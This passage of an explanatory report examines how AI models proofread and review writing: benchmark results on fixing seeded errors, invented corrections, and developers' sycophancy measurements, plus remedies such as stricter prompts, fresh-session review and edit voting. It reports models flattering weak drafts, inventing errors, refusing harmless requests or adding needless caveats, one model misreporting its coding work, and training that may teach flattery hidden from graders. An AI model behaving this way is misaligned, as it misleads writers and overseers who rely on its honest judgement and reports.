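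The model under test then receives up to 2,000 words at a time and is asked to proofread the text carefully and fix errors while preserving the meaning. It is not told how many errors there are or what kinds to expect. It has up to three turns with each portion, and it can either find and replace particular words or replace a whole paragraph.

If an edit restores the original wording, the error counts as fixed. If the model changes the error to something else, a judge decides whether the new wording is also correct. In the latest results, Revise used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The table shows how this would work if someone had changed "could not afford to buy" in the library paragraph to "could not afford to by".

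| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes "by" to "buy" | Fixed, because it matches the original |
| Changes "by" to "purchase" | Fixed, if the judge accepts it |
| Changes "by" to "bye" | Bad fix, if the judge rejects it |
| Leaves "by" alone | Missed |
| Changes "closed in March" to "shut its doors in March" | No effect on any of these rates |

Revise runs each model three times on every dataset at each setting. It averages the scores within each dataset and then averages the 11 results, so a short dataset counts as much as a long one. The published costs imply that each dataset has roughly 50 seeded errors in an average of 9,000 words. That is about as many as in the earlier example of a careless draft, and far more than a polished article would contain.

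### Successive models on ErrataBench

The table combines results from Revise's *Best AI model for proofreading*, published in summer 2026, with results from the August and November versions of a later article. The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Results dated | Fixed | Missed | Bad fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | June | 91.9% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
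| GPT-5.5 | High | June | 94.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | August | 96.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | November | 96.1% | 3.9% together | |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | November | 95.4% | 4.6% together | |
| Claude Fable 5 | High | June | 95.0% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | August | 95.7% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | November | 94.7% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | June | 92.5% | 6.4% | 1.1% |
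| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | June | 92.1% | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not stated | November | 91.4% | 8.6% together | |

The combined figures and the 3.4% for Opus 5 are 100% minus the published rates. The June article lists Fable 5's reasoning setting as "high" in its table but "medium" in its text.

OpenAI's models improved quickly at first. GPT-5.4 failed to fix 8.1% of the seeded errors correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.5%, with declines in both missed errors and bad fixes. Progress has since levelled off, with GPT-6 Astra doing slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus models made a similar jump. Opus 4.8 was outside the top five in June, so it must have failed on at least 8.1%, while Opus 5 failed on 4.3%. The Gemini models showed no such progress, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about a point below Gemini 3 Flash.

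The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is less clearly an improvement. For every 1,000 seeded errors, Opus 5.5 made about five fewer bad fixes but missed 15 more errors. A model that had become more reluctant to edit, but no better at recognising errors, would produce this pattern. The counts are also small, since a rate of 0.4% over three runs of 11 datasets, each with about 50 errors, means only six or seven bad fixes.

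Differences between reasoning settings can be larger than differences between generations. Opus 5 fixed 95.7% of the errors with low reasoning and 86.5% with none, twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. (Revise gave the lower figure as 85.6% in August, so either the result changed or one of the figures has two digits swapped.) The older Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 did best with no reasoning, while Opus 5.5 did best with high reasoning and fell to 91.6% with low.

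Revise reports that models that reason at length tend to get lost when they receive longer portions of text and fewer turns to edit them. Revise's tables show each model at its best setting, which a writer using a chatbot may not have chosen and often can't see.

### Edits outside the seeded errors

Revise sells a document editor that offers most of these models, and its articles about the results recommend that editor. It therefore has an interest in making AI proofreading look good, but less of a stake in which model scores best. It has published its code, data and results, so others can check them.

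Revise says the test does not measure every unwanted change elsewhere in a document. Its June and August articles were less careful, describing bad fixes simply as attempted changes that were wrong and claiming that the leading models "rarely break anything". The November version defines bad fixes as wrong repairs of seeded errors and advises writers to review every proposed edit.

Because of this omission, a model that fixed 95% of the seeded errors and also reworded 200 correct phrases would have the same fix rate and bad-fix rate as one that fixed the same errors and left those phrases alone. ErrataBench also measures the number of errors fixed per 100 characters of editing, which might expose some needless changes. But a model that replaced a whole paragraph to correct one word would also score badly on this measure.

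ErrataBench cannot show that models now report fewer errors in clean text, because every text in the test contains planted errors and the published rates leave out the most relevant edits.

### Old and new models on the same clean text

No one appears to have published a direct test, which would give an older and a newer model the same error-free prose with the same request and count the errors each one reported. Kai and colleagues used clean paragraphs, but they compared recent models from different developers, not successive models from the same developer. *M-GATE* gave 53 models the same sentences, including correct ones, but linguists had written them to trick models, so the results can't show how often each model would object to ordinary prose.

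Precision scores from different tests can't reliably show whether models have improved. In 2023, GPT-4 had a precision of 67.5% when describing how learners' German sentences differed from corrected versions. In 2025, GPT-5 had a precision of 68% when checking Wikipedia's featured articles. The similar scores don't mean there was no progress, because GPT-4 was given the corrected sentences, whereas GPT-5 had to search polished articles for errors that experienced editors had missed.

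The closest comparison comes from code. Jin and Chen tested whether models would reject correct programs from the HumanEval set, once in 2025 and again in 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in both tests. With the plainest request, both rejected far fewer programs the second time, so something about the second test made models less likely to reject correct programs. The researchers replaced only Claude with a newer version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 22.0% of the correct programs in the first test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% in the second.

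The newer Claude rejected slightly more programs than the older one. If the second test was easier to pass, it should have rejected fewer, even if the model had not improved. This is weak evidence, because the two tests differed in ways that may not affect every model equally, and neither Claude model is current. But it does not support the assumption that each new generation raises fewer false alarms.

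### Reports from people who use models to proofread

People who proofread with chatbots have described their experience over the past year, but rarely in a way that lets anyone count the failures. In October 2025, the blogger at ANIAT first complained that ChatGPT's false reports wasted time, then found them acceptably few. By then, however, the blogger had changed the prompt to ask the models for only actual errors, not style suggestions, so the improvement may not be due to better models.

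By December the blogger, who writes as Dr. Drang, was happy with the results overall. *Final (?) version of my LLM proofreading macro* (2025) reports that the two chatbots together seem to catch almost every typo and badly built sentence, and that one almost always finds mistakes the other misses. But both still flagged correct text as wrong. Claude suggested changing "watchOS 26", the name of Apple's current watch software, to "watchOS 11", on the grounds that no version 26 existed.

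That overcorrection probably came from training data that ended before Apple adopted the new number. A more recent model would accept "watchOS 26", but it could make the same mistake about a product released after its own training. Every generation of models will therefore make some such false corrections, about different facts each time, unless the models can look up the current facts.

In January 2026 the blogger began asking for an edited copy of each post instead of a list. According to *Proofreading with Writing Tools* (2026), Apple's built-in proofreader worked surprisingly well but deleted or replaced footnote markers whenever they appeared. *Proofreading with the Claude API* describes a similar setup with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither post reports how many of the suggested changes were unnecessary. Over four months the blogger changed the request, the reply format and some of the models,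 so the posts show that false reports persisted but not whether they became rarer.

*LLMs for Technical Editing* reports a 2026 trial in which two Claude models edited the same published article, to which an editor had added 23 errors. Claude Fable 5 caught 21 of the errors, including all 16 that Opus 4.8 caught. One of the five that only Fable caught was the doubled word in "short and and snappy". Both models caught all four errors of logic and structure.

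Opus also invented an error of logic. The article described a service that never appeared in an AI assistant's web search results, yet the assistant recommended it. The writer concluded from this that the service was better at getting recommended by AI than at appearing in searches. Opus called the conclusion backwards, but the editor points out that it follows from what happened. Fable did not object to the sentence.

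The single invented error can't be turned into a rate, because the editor does not report how many objections each model raised in total. The editor, who admits to a bias against using AI for this work, also found cases where both models noticed a real problem but misdiagnosed it. In one sentence the editor had changed "it's" to "they're", which no longer agreed with the noun. Both models ignored the grammar and objected to the curly apostrophe. When the models were asked which section the article could best do without, Opus chose one that Fable called the most valuable in the piece, and Fable chose another.

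A model that finds new errors in a text that has already been checked hasn't necessarily improved. The author of a textbook on category theory had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT check the whole book for its third edition. A few months later, Claude and Gemini each found more errors, fewer than half of which were found by both. Logic Matters' *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* (2026) says that a final check with ChatGPT then supplied over a quarter of the serious mistakes on the author's list. A reader pointed out, and the author accepted, that a model's output varies from one run to the next, so the same model might have found new errors too.

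The author had also told the models that the book's relaxed style was intentional, but they still gave a lot of advice about style. The post does not mention invented errors.

Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, had not yet seen the AI code review tool under discussion firmly report a bug that wasn't there. Its more tentative reports were of lower quality. This is one programmer's impression, and Jin and Chen's much higher false alarm rates come from older models that had to give a verdict on every program.

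### What the developers' sycophancy figures measure

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI began to train directly against sycophancy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company graded replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better).

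OpenAI also examined a random sample of replies to real users in an early trial. GPT-5's standard model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The company called this measurement preliminary.

Anthropic has compared its models in several ways. *Deconstruct* (2026) quotes the Claude 4 system card, which says that Opus 4 was somewhat more likely than Sonnet 3.7 to "enthusiastically reinforce the user's values". Anthropic thought this might include some forms of sycophancy. According to *Protecting well being of users*, a copy of an Anthropic post, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 in automated tests for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's results on user wellbeing are comparable to Opus 4.8's.

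| Models compared | What the developer measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 (standard) | Sycophancy score on fixed messages | 0.145 to 0.052 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 (standard) | Sycophancy in a sample of real replies | Down 69% (free) and 75% (paid) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 | Enthusiastic support for the user's values | Somewhat more common |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 models | Sycophancy and encouraging delusions | Down 70% to 85% |
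| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | User wellbeing | Comparable |

These results don't form a continuous series because they measure different things, including support for someone's values, encouragement of delusions, and wellbeing, which covers more than sycophancy. None of the figures are for Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's measurements have changed too. In October 2025, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests for sensitive conversations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on other kinds of honesty. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, for example, Sol made misleading claims about its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI warns that its test data and grading methods change, so scores in older cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Astra's results therefore can't be added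 to the series from 0.145 to 0.052.

None of these measurements gives a separate result for feedback on writing. Some of OpenAI's real conversations presumably involved drafts, but the average over all conversations could fall sharply even if feedback on drafts didn't change. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, that 2% of all replies concerned drafts, and that 60% of the replies about drafts were flattering. Flattery about drafts would then account for 1.2 of the 10 percentage points. If sycophancy in all other replies fell from 8.8 points to 1.9, the total would drop to 3.1%, which matches OpenAI's 69% reduction, while feedback on drafts stayed as flattering as before. OpenAI's training probably did reduce some praise for drafts, but we can't tell how much from its figures.

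Training against a sycophancy score can also teach a model to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 figures, welcomes the fall but warns that targeting obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that people don't notice. Subtle flattery can easily go unnoticed in feedback on writing. A grader can easily recognise "masterful" as flattery, but would have to read the essay closely to tell whether "balances irony and sincerity well" is a real observation.

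Tests on writing suggest that the problem continued after GPT-4o, since GPT-5 overpraised a blogger's unfinished notes despite its better score. Heilig's experiments with nonsense, which come closest to comparing model generations on prose, show no clear improvement across OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

### Whether less flattery has meant too much criticism

A developer that penalises praise could produce a model that withholds it from good writing. In the earlier example of preference training, the final model wrote glowing reviews for 94% of weak drafts and 98% of good ones. If further training divided the odds of a glowing review by 500 for every draft, those rates would fall to about 3% and 9%. The model would do very well on a test for flattery, but about nine out of ten good drafts would not get a glowing review.

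Some evidence suggests that a recent model underpraises good work. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 gave the most deserving contributions less than a quarter of the praise they warranted. But the researchers did not test an older OpenAI model the same way, so the shortfall may have nothing to do with training against flattery. It also doesn't show that the model criticizes work needlessly.

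Scores for research papers hint at a larger shift. GPT-5-mini gave papers much higher scores than human reviewers did, and GPT-5.4 gave slightly lower ones. GPT-5.5 gave a set of ICLR papers an average of only 3.6, although half had been accepted. However, these results come from three research teams that used different papers and instructions, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the others. A low score also doesn't show that a review's criticisms are false.

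The harsh remarks in *LLMs for Technical Editing* are weaker evidence. Fable wrote that the opening of one section insulted the readers it was meant to persuade. But the editor had asked Fable to quote the line where a reader would stop reading, so it had to name such a line to answer as asked.

OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite for its latest model, Astra. The company reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". But those tests measured how models handle sensitive subjects, so Astra could still criticize people's writing unfairly.

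## What reduces false praise and false corrections

The easiest way to get fewer false corrections is to make an AI reviewer report less, but it will then miss more real errors. Similarly, a model that praises less will leave out some praise that the writer has earned. Other remedies add a step, such as searching the draft or reviewing it a second time. Writers can try most of these remedies themselves, but training the model is up to developers.

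### Asking for errors and nothing else

Telling the model to answer "no errors found" when that is true removes the assumption that the text must contain errors, but it doesn't prevent overcorrection. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models on sentences from BEA-19, the standard English test. Their plainest request told the model to copy the sentence if it had no errors. The models still made many needless changes, often with a precision below 45%. The models that Kai and colleagues tested could return an empty list and also kept editing clean text. Neither study tried the same request without this option, so it may have helped a little. The option can also make a model too lenient, as when GPT-3.5 called many of Rashkin and colleagues' damaged stories perfect.

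In their next request, Karpo and Chernodub demanded "MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and banned paraphrasing and style changes. A third version of the request added eight worked examples. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The last two columns are calculated from the model's precision and recall.

| Request | Precision | Recall | Right edits per 100 errors | False edits per 100 errors |
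|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.3% | 46.9% | 47 | 57 |
| Minimal edits only | 56.4% | 27.6% | 28 | 21 |
| Minimal edits, with examples | 58.1% | 30.1% | 30 | 22 |

The stricter instruction removed more than 60% of the false edits, but also about 40% of the correct ones. Recall fell by 6 to 22 percentage points across the seven models. F0.5, which weights precision above recall, still rose for six of them and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6. The stricter wording is therefore a poor choice for a writer who would rather reject a few bad suggestions than miss an error.

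Karpo and Chernodub then had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the requests one change at a time, under a researcher's guidance, and kept only changes that raised F0.5. The version for Google's Gemini models listed what to fix and what to leave alone, and gave five examples, one of which needed no correction. With this request, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 0.783, close to the 0.787 of the best single model trained for the task. Few writers have thousands of corrected sentences for tuning a request, but anyone can list what the model should leave alone and include an example of a correct sentence left unchanged.

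Submitting several sentences together also reduced the number of edits and improved F0.5. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, but they did not establish this. Someone who pastes a whole essay into a chatbot already submits many sentences at once.

The blogger at ANIAT had trouble stopping chatbots from giving style advice. The blogger's instructions now include a sentence that Claude proposed, "Only report actual errors, not style suggestions", and tell the models to ignore quoted text, web addresses and code. As a result, the models may not mention an awkward sentence or a word that the writer miscopied from a source. The blogger gives no counts from before and after the change.

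A writer can also require the model to quote the exact words it objects to and, if the lines are numbered, give the line number. This makes invented errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. It may also discourage some useful criticism, since a missing step in an argument has no words to quote. The writer can ask about missing material separately.

### Asking for a judgement

The simplest precaution against false praise is not to tell the model who wrote the text or whether the user likes it. Sharma and colleagues found that both kinds of information changed the feedback, and Tan, Phalen and Demszky found that labels describing a student did too. "Assess this story" is therefore a safer request than "Assess my story". However, the model then can't take account of the writer's age or experience, so an eight-year-old may not get praise that is warranted at that age. Anonymity also doesn't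 help if the model praises every text equally.

Telling a model not to flatter is less dependable than having it consider how it would answer if the request had suggested the opposite. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when the wording of a request leaned one way or the other. An instruction to avoid sycophancy reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the models consider the opposite request brought the shift close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. The experiment tested opinions rather than feedback on drafts. A writer could adapt the method by asking the model to consider how it would review the story if the sender had disliked it, but no published study seems to have tested this.

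Asking for harsh criticism can remove deserved praise as well as false praise. When a blogger asked GPT-5 for it, the tone of the feedback turned negative for both a finished essay and unfinished notes.

General praise can't answer a writer who asks which of two openings for the library paragraph is better. Asking for the three most serious faults in order also makes the model say what matters most. Both requests are plausible ways to reduce unwarranted praise, but nobody appears to have tested whether they do. *FOXGLOVE* had models rank their most urgent comments on student essays, but did not compare this with an ordinary request for an opinion.

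A comparison can show which of two openings is better, but not whether either is good. The model may also choose for the wrong reason, as when an AI reviewer in *LLM-REVal* preferred papers with invented results. Asking a model to rank a text's faults implies that there are some, so the model could invent them unless it is also allowed to answer that it found no serious fault.

### Checking reports against the draft

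Before the writer sees a reported error, software can reject it if the quoted words are not in the draft or if the replacement is the same as the quotation. Programming assistants' editing tools already apply a version of the first rule, and the researchers who tested GPT-4 on German grammar used the second.

In the invented review of the library paragraph, these rules would remove the report about "councill" and the suggestion to replace "closed in March" with itself. That would leave the false report about the comma and the correct one about "recieved", so precision would rise from 25% to 50% without reducing recall. The rules don't check whether a comma is correct, and they don't apply to praise such as "masterful".

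The rules can also discard a real error, because a silent repair such as changing "received" to "received" breaks both. It takes the writer some time, but it is safer to set such reports aside and compare them with the draft, using the steps described earlier for identical edits.

In Bayer's experiment with Wikipedia articles, checking ChatGPT's claims against the page would have removed five of the 13 wrong ones and raised its precision from 68% to 75%.

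### A second review in a fresh session

A chatbot draws on its earlier replies when it writes the next one, so a second review in the same conversation is not independent of the first. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether starting a new conversation helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 Korean texts, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were deliberately added to each. The same model then reviewed the texts under four conditions.

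| Review | Precision | Recall | Reports per text that matched no seeded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 3.1 |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 3.2 |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 4.2 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 4.4 |

The review in a fresh session with only the text had an F1 score of 28.6%, significantly higher than the 21.7% for a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). The first review in the same session scored 27.1%, and the gap between it and the fresh session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Adding the original request to the fresh session seemed to make the review worse, but this was also inconclusive (p = 0.057).

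Song originally reported a clearer advantage for fresh sessions, but later re-examined the records and found that 92% of the findings from one run appeared word for word in the program that wrote the results file. Nobody could confirm that the model had produced those findings, so Song excluded the run, and the advantage over a single review in the same session was no longer significant. Language also complicates the comparison, because the fresh sessions produced reviews in English and the others in Korean, while the scoring software compared both with a Korean answer key.

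The experiment had the model review its own work, but a writer usually asks a model to review text it didn't write. The experiment also tested a fresh review of the whole text, but a writer who already has a list of corrections may prefer to check each one. Park and colleagues tried something similar when they asked two GPT-4 models to choose between cautious and overcorrected versions, and precision fell.

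When an AI flags an error in a sentence, it may be better to paste the sentence into a new conversation without the complaint and ask whether it is acceptable as it stands. A question about "the unnecessary comma" assumes the comma is unnecessary. No one seems to have measured how well this works. If the second check confirmed 80% of real errors and 30% of invented ones, for example, it would reject 70% of the invented errors but also 20% of the real ones.

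| Draft | Real and false reports before | Real and false reports after | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, with 50 errors | 45 and 3 | 36 and 0.9 | 94% → 98% |
| Careful, with 2 errors | 1.8 and 3 | 1.4 and 0.9 | 38% → 62% |

A second look at every report removes about two false corrections from the feedback on either draft. It also removes nine real corrections on the careless draft, but on average less than half of one on the careful draft. Checking every report is therefore more worthwhile near the end of the work.

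### Voting over several corrections

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* describes a method that needs no further training and works as follows.

1. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Software compares each version with the original and lists the separate edits.
3. The software counts how many of the eight versions contain each edit.
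4. It applies only the edits that reach a chosen threshold, such as six out of eight.

Voting on edits relies on real errors having fewer possible repairs than sound sentences have possible rewordings. In one example, a single correction by Llama 3.1 8B fixed "when the semester start", but also changed "can not" and replaced the British spelling "travelling" with "traveling". When an edit needed seven votes, only the change from "start" to "starts" remained.

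Suppose a model produces five versions and an edit needs at least three votes. If the edit appears in each version with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of surviving is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table gives this chance for four invented edits, along with their chance of appearing in all five versions.

| Edit | Chance of appearing in one version | Survives with three votes | Survives with five votes |
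|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious real error | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| Occasional spurious correction | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Subtle real error | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| Habitual spurious correction | 80% | 94% | 33% |

The first two rows show why voting helps, and the other two show its limits. A majority vote favours edits that the model makes often, whether or not they are right. The writer is therefore more likely to see the model's habitual mistakes and less likely to be told about subtle real errors.

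The researchers tested the method on nine sets of texts in seven languages. It worked best on CWEB-G, the English set with the fewest errors. The table compares a single correction with the result of the vote. The number of false edits per 100 real errors is calculated from precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False edits per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4% → 40.8% | 63.9% → 52.1% | 153 → 76 |
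| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% → 37.9% | 61.5% → 33.1% | 249 → 54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.0% → 42.0% | 53.5% → 46.8% | 95 → 65 |

When an edit was kept only if all eight versions contained it, Llama made about 195 fewer false edits per 100 real errors but fixed 28 fewer of those errors. This threshold had worked best on separate development data. More than half of the remaining edits still did not match the reference. For texts where the reference answers also improved the style, the best threshold was one to three versions.

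Edits that appeared in more of the versions were also more likely to be right, so a proofreading tool could show how many versions contain each edit and let the writer set the minimum. Generating eight versions takes more computing, though the researchers found little benefit in generating more than eight. The three models are small, and larger models may behave differently.

### When every reviewer agrees on a false fault

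The 16% figure assumes that every false correction has the same 30% chance of appearing in each version. Suppose instead that three in ten of the model's potential false corrections appear every time and the rest never appear. The average is still 30%, but every false correction that appears will survive the vote, however many versions the model produces. For example, a model whose training data ended before the release of watchOS 26 might reject that name in every version.

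*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes using many AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, to look for security flaws in software. In one extreme case, more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist, including all ten assigned to review it. Another copy of the model that had not seen the earlier discussion then ran a practical test and found no such flaw. The agents had all relied on the same mistaken assumption, so each additional endorsement added almost no evidence.

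Using models from different companies may help, but those models can still make the same mistakes. Agarwal cites research finding that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In another of Agarwal's searches, a model from a second family found errors in three of 19 repairs that the first family had approved.

Agarwal responded by assigning some agents to disprove each suspected flaw and requiring a practical test before reporting it. The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, but the agents unanimously rejected one real flaw, which Agarwal recovered only by having another agent look at it differently. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the process missed, and one person ran the whole project, so these results don't show how well each precaution works.

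The closest thing to a practical test of a proofreading correction is whether a source outside the model can confirm it. A dictionary can settle the spelling of "recieved", and the manufacturer's website can settle whether watchOS 26 exists. Neither an outside source nor a unanimous panel of models can settle whether one acceptable phrase is "more standard" than another.

### Training on sentences that need no correction

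*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* traces overcorrection to training that makes models favour probable, fluent wording. Training them on examples of careful correction can counteract this.

The training examples need to include sentences with nothing wrong, so that the model learns when to leave a sentence alone as well as how to repair one. According to Karpo and Chernodub, some earlier grammar correction systems left error-free sentences out of their training data. The researchers who produced the 0.787 score instead trained Google's Gemma 2 model on corrections and gradually increased the share of sentences that needed no edit.

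Even a specially trained model can make many false edits on fairly clean text. The voting experiment included a version of Llama 2 trained with rewards for good individual edits. Its precision was 75.8% on BEA-19 but only 42.8% on the cleaner CWEB-G. Voting raised its precision there slightly but lowered its recall from 47.0% to 38.6%, so its F0.5 did not improve.

Training can also make a model correct fewer real errors. In Park and colleagues' study, it lowered Llama 2 13B's recall on one of two tests. A model trained this way is less useful to people who want help with awkward phrasing, because it has learned to leave such phrasing alone.

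### Training against flattery

A developer can reward a model separately for several kinds of honesty, so that one overall score doesn't hide the differences between them. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including resisting pressure from the user, keeping to the supplied evidence and getting the facts right. The method reduced one form of sycophancy, in which the user hints at an answer before the model gives its own, by up to 17 percentage points. Training had not included this form of pressure. None of the five parts measures whether praise for a draft is deserved, so a developer would need to add one that does.

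Removing flattering examples from the training data may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined preference training in which one model supplies the preferred answers and another the rejected ones. It reports that the trained model became more sycophantic when the first model was more sycophantic relative to the second, even though no single example looked sycophantic. Filtering reduced the problem only if the researchers removed much of the data, which would also remove whatever else those examples teach.

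Changing preference training alone may also come too late. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each major stage of training in three open models and found that it was typically well established before preference training began. This is evidence against preference training as the main cause, although Shapira and colleagues found that it can make sycophancy worse. Zehr recommends starting with the text that models first learn from and the example dialogues they later imitate. For feedback on writing, developers could add reviews that praise only good drafts to this data, but Zehr did not test that.

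Training a model to keep its position under pressure can also make it reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives this warning in its title. For example, if a model wrongly objects to a comma and the writer explains why the comma is correct, the model should withdraw its objection, but it might refuse if it treats every disagreement as pressure.

Researchers have curbed chatbots' habit of calling almost any question excellent, according to *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026), an October article on the French technology site Clubic. A model could lose that habit and still overpraise drafts, because complimenting a question is separate from judging a piece of writing.

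*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which appears to be the study described in Clubic's *« Tu as raison »*, presents a method for adjusting praise and agreement separately. Developers might use it to make a model praise less without making it more argumentative. But turning praise down would probably remove earned compliments too, because the method doesn't distinguish them from empty ones.
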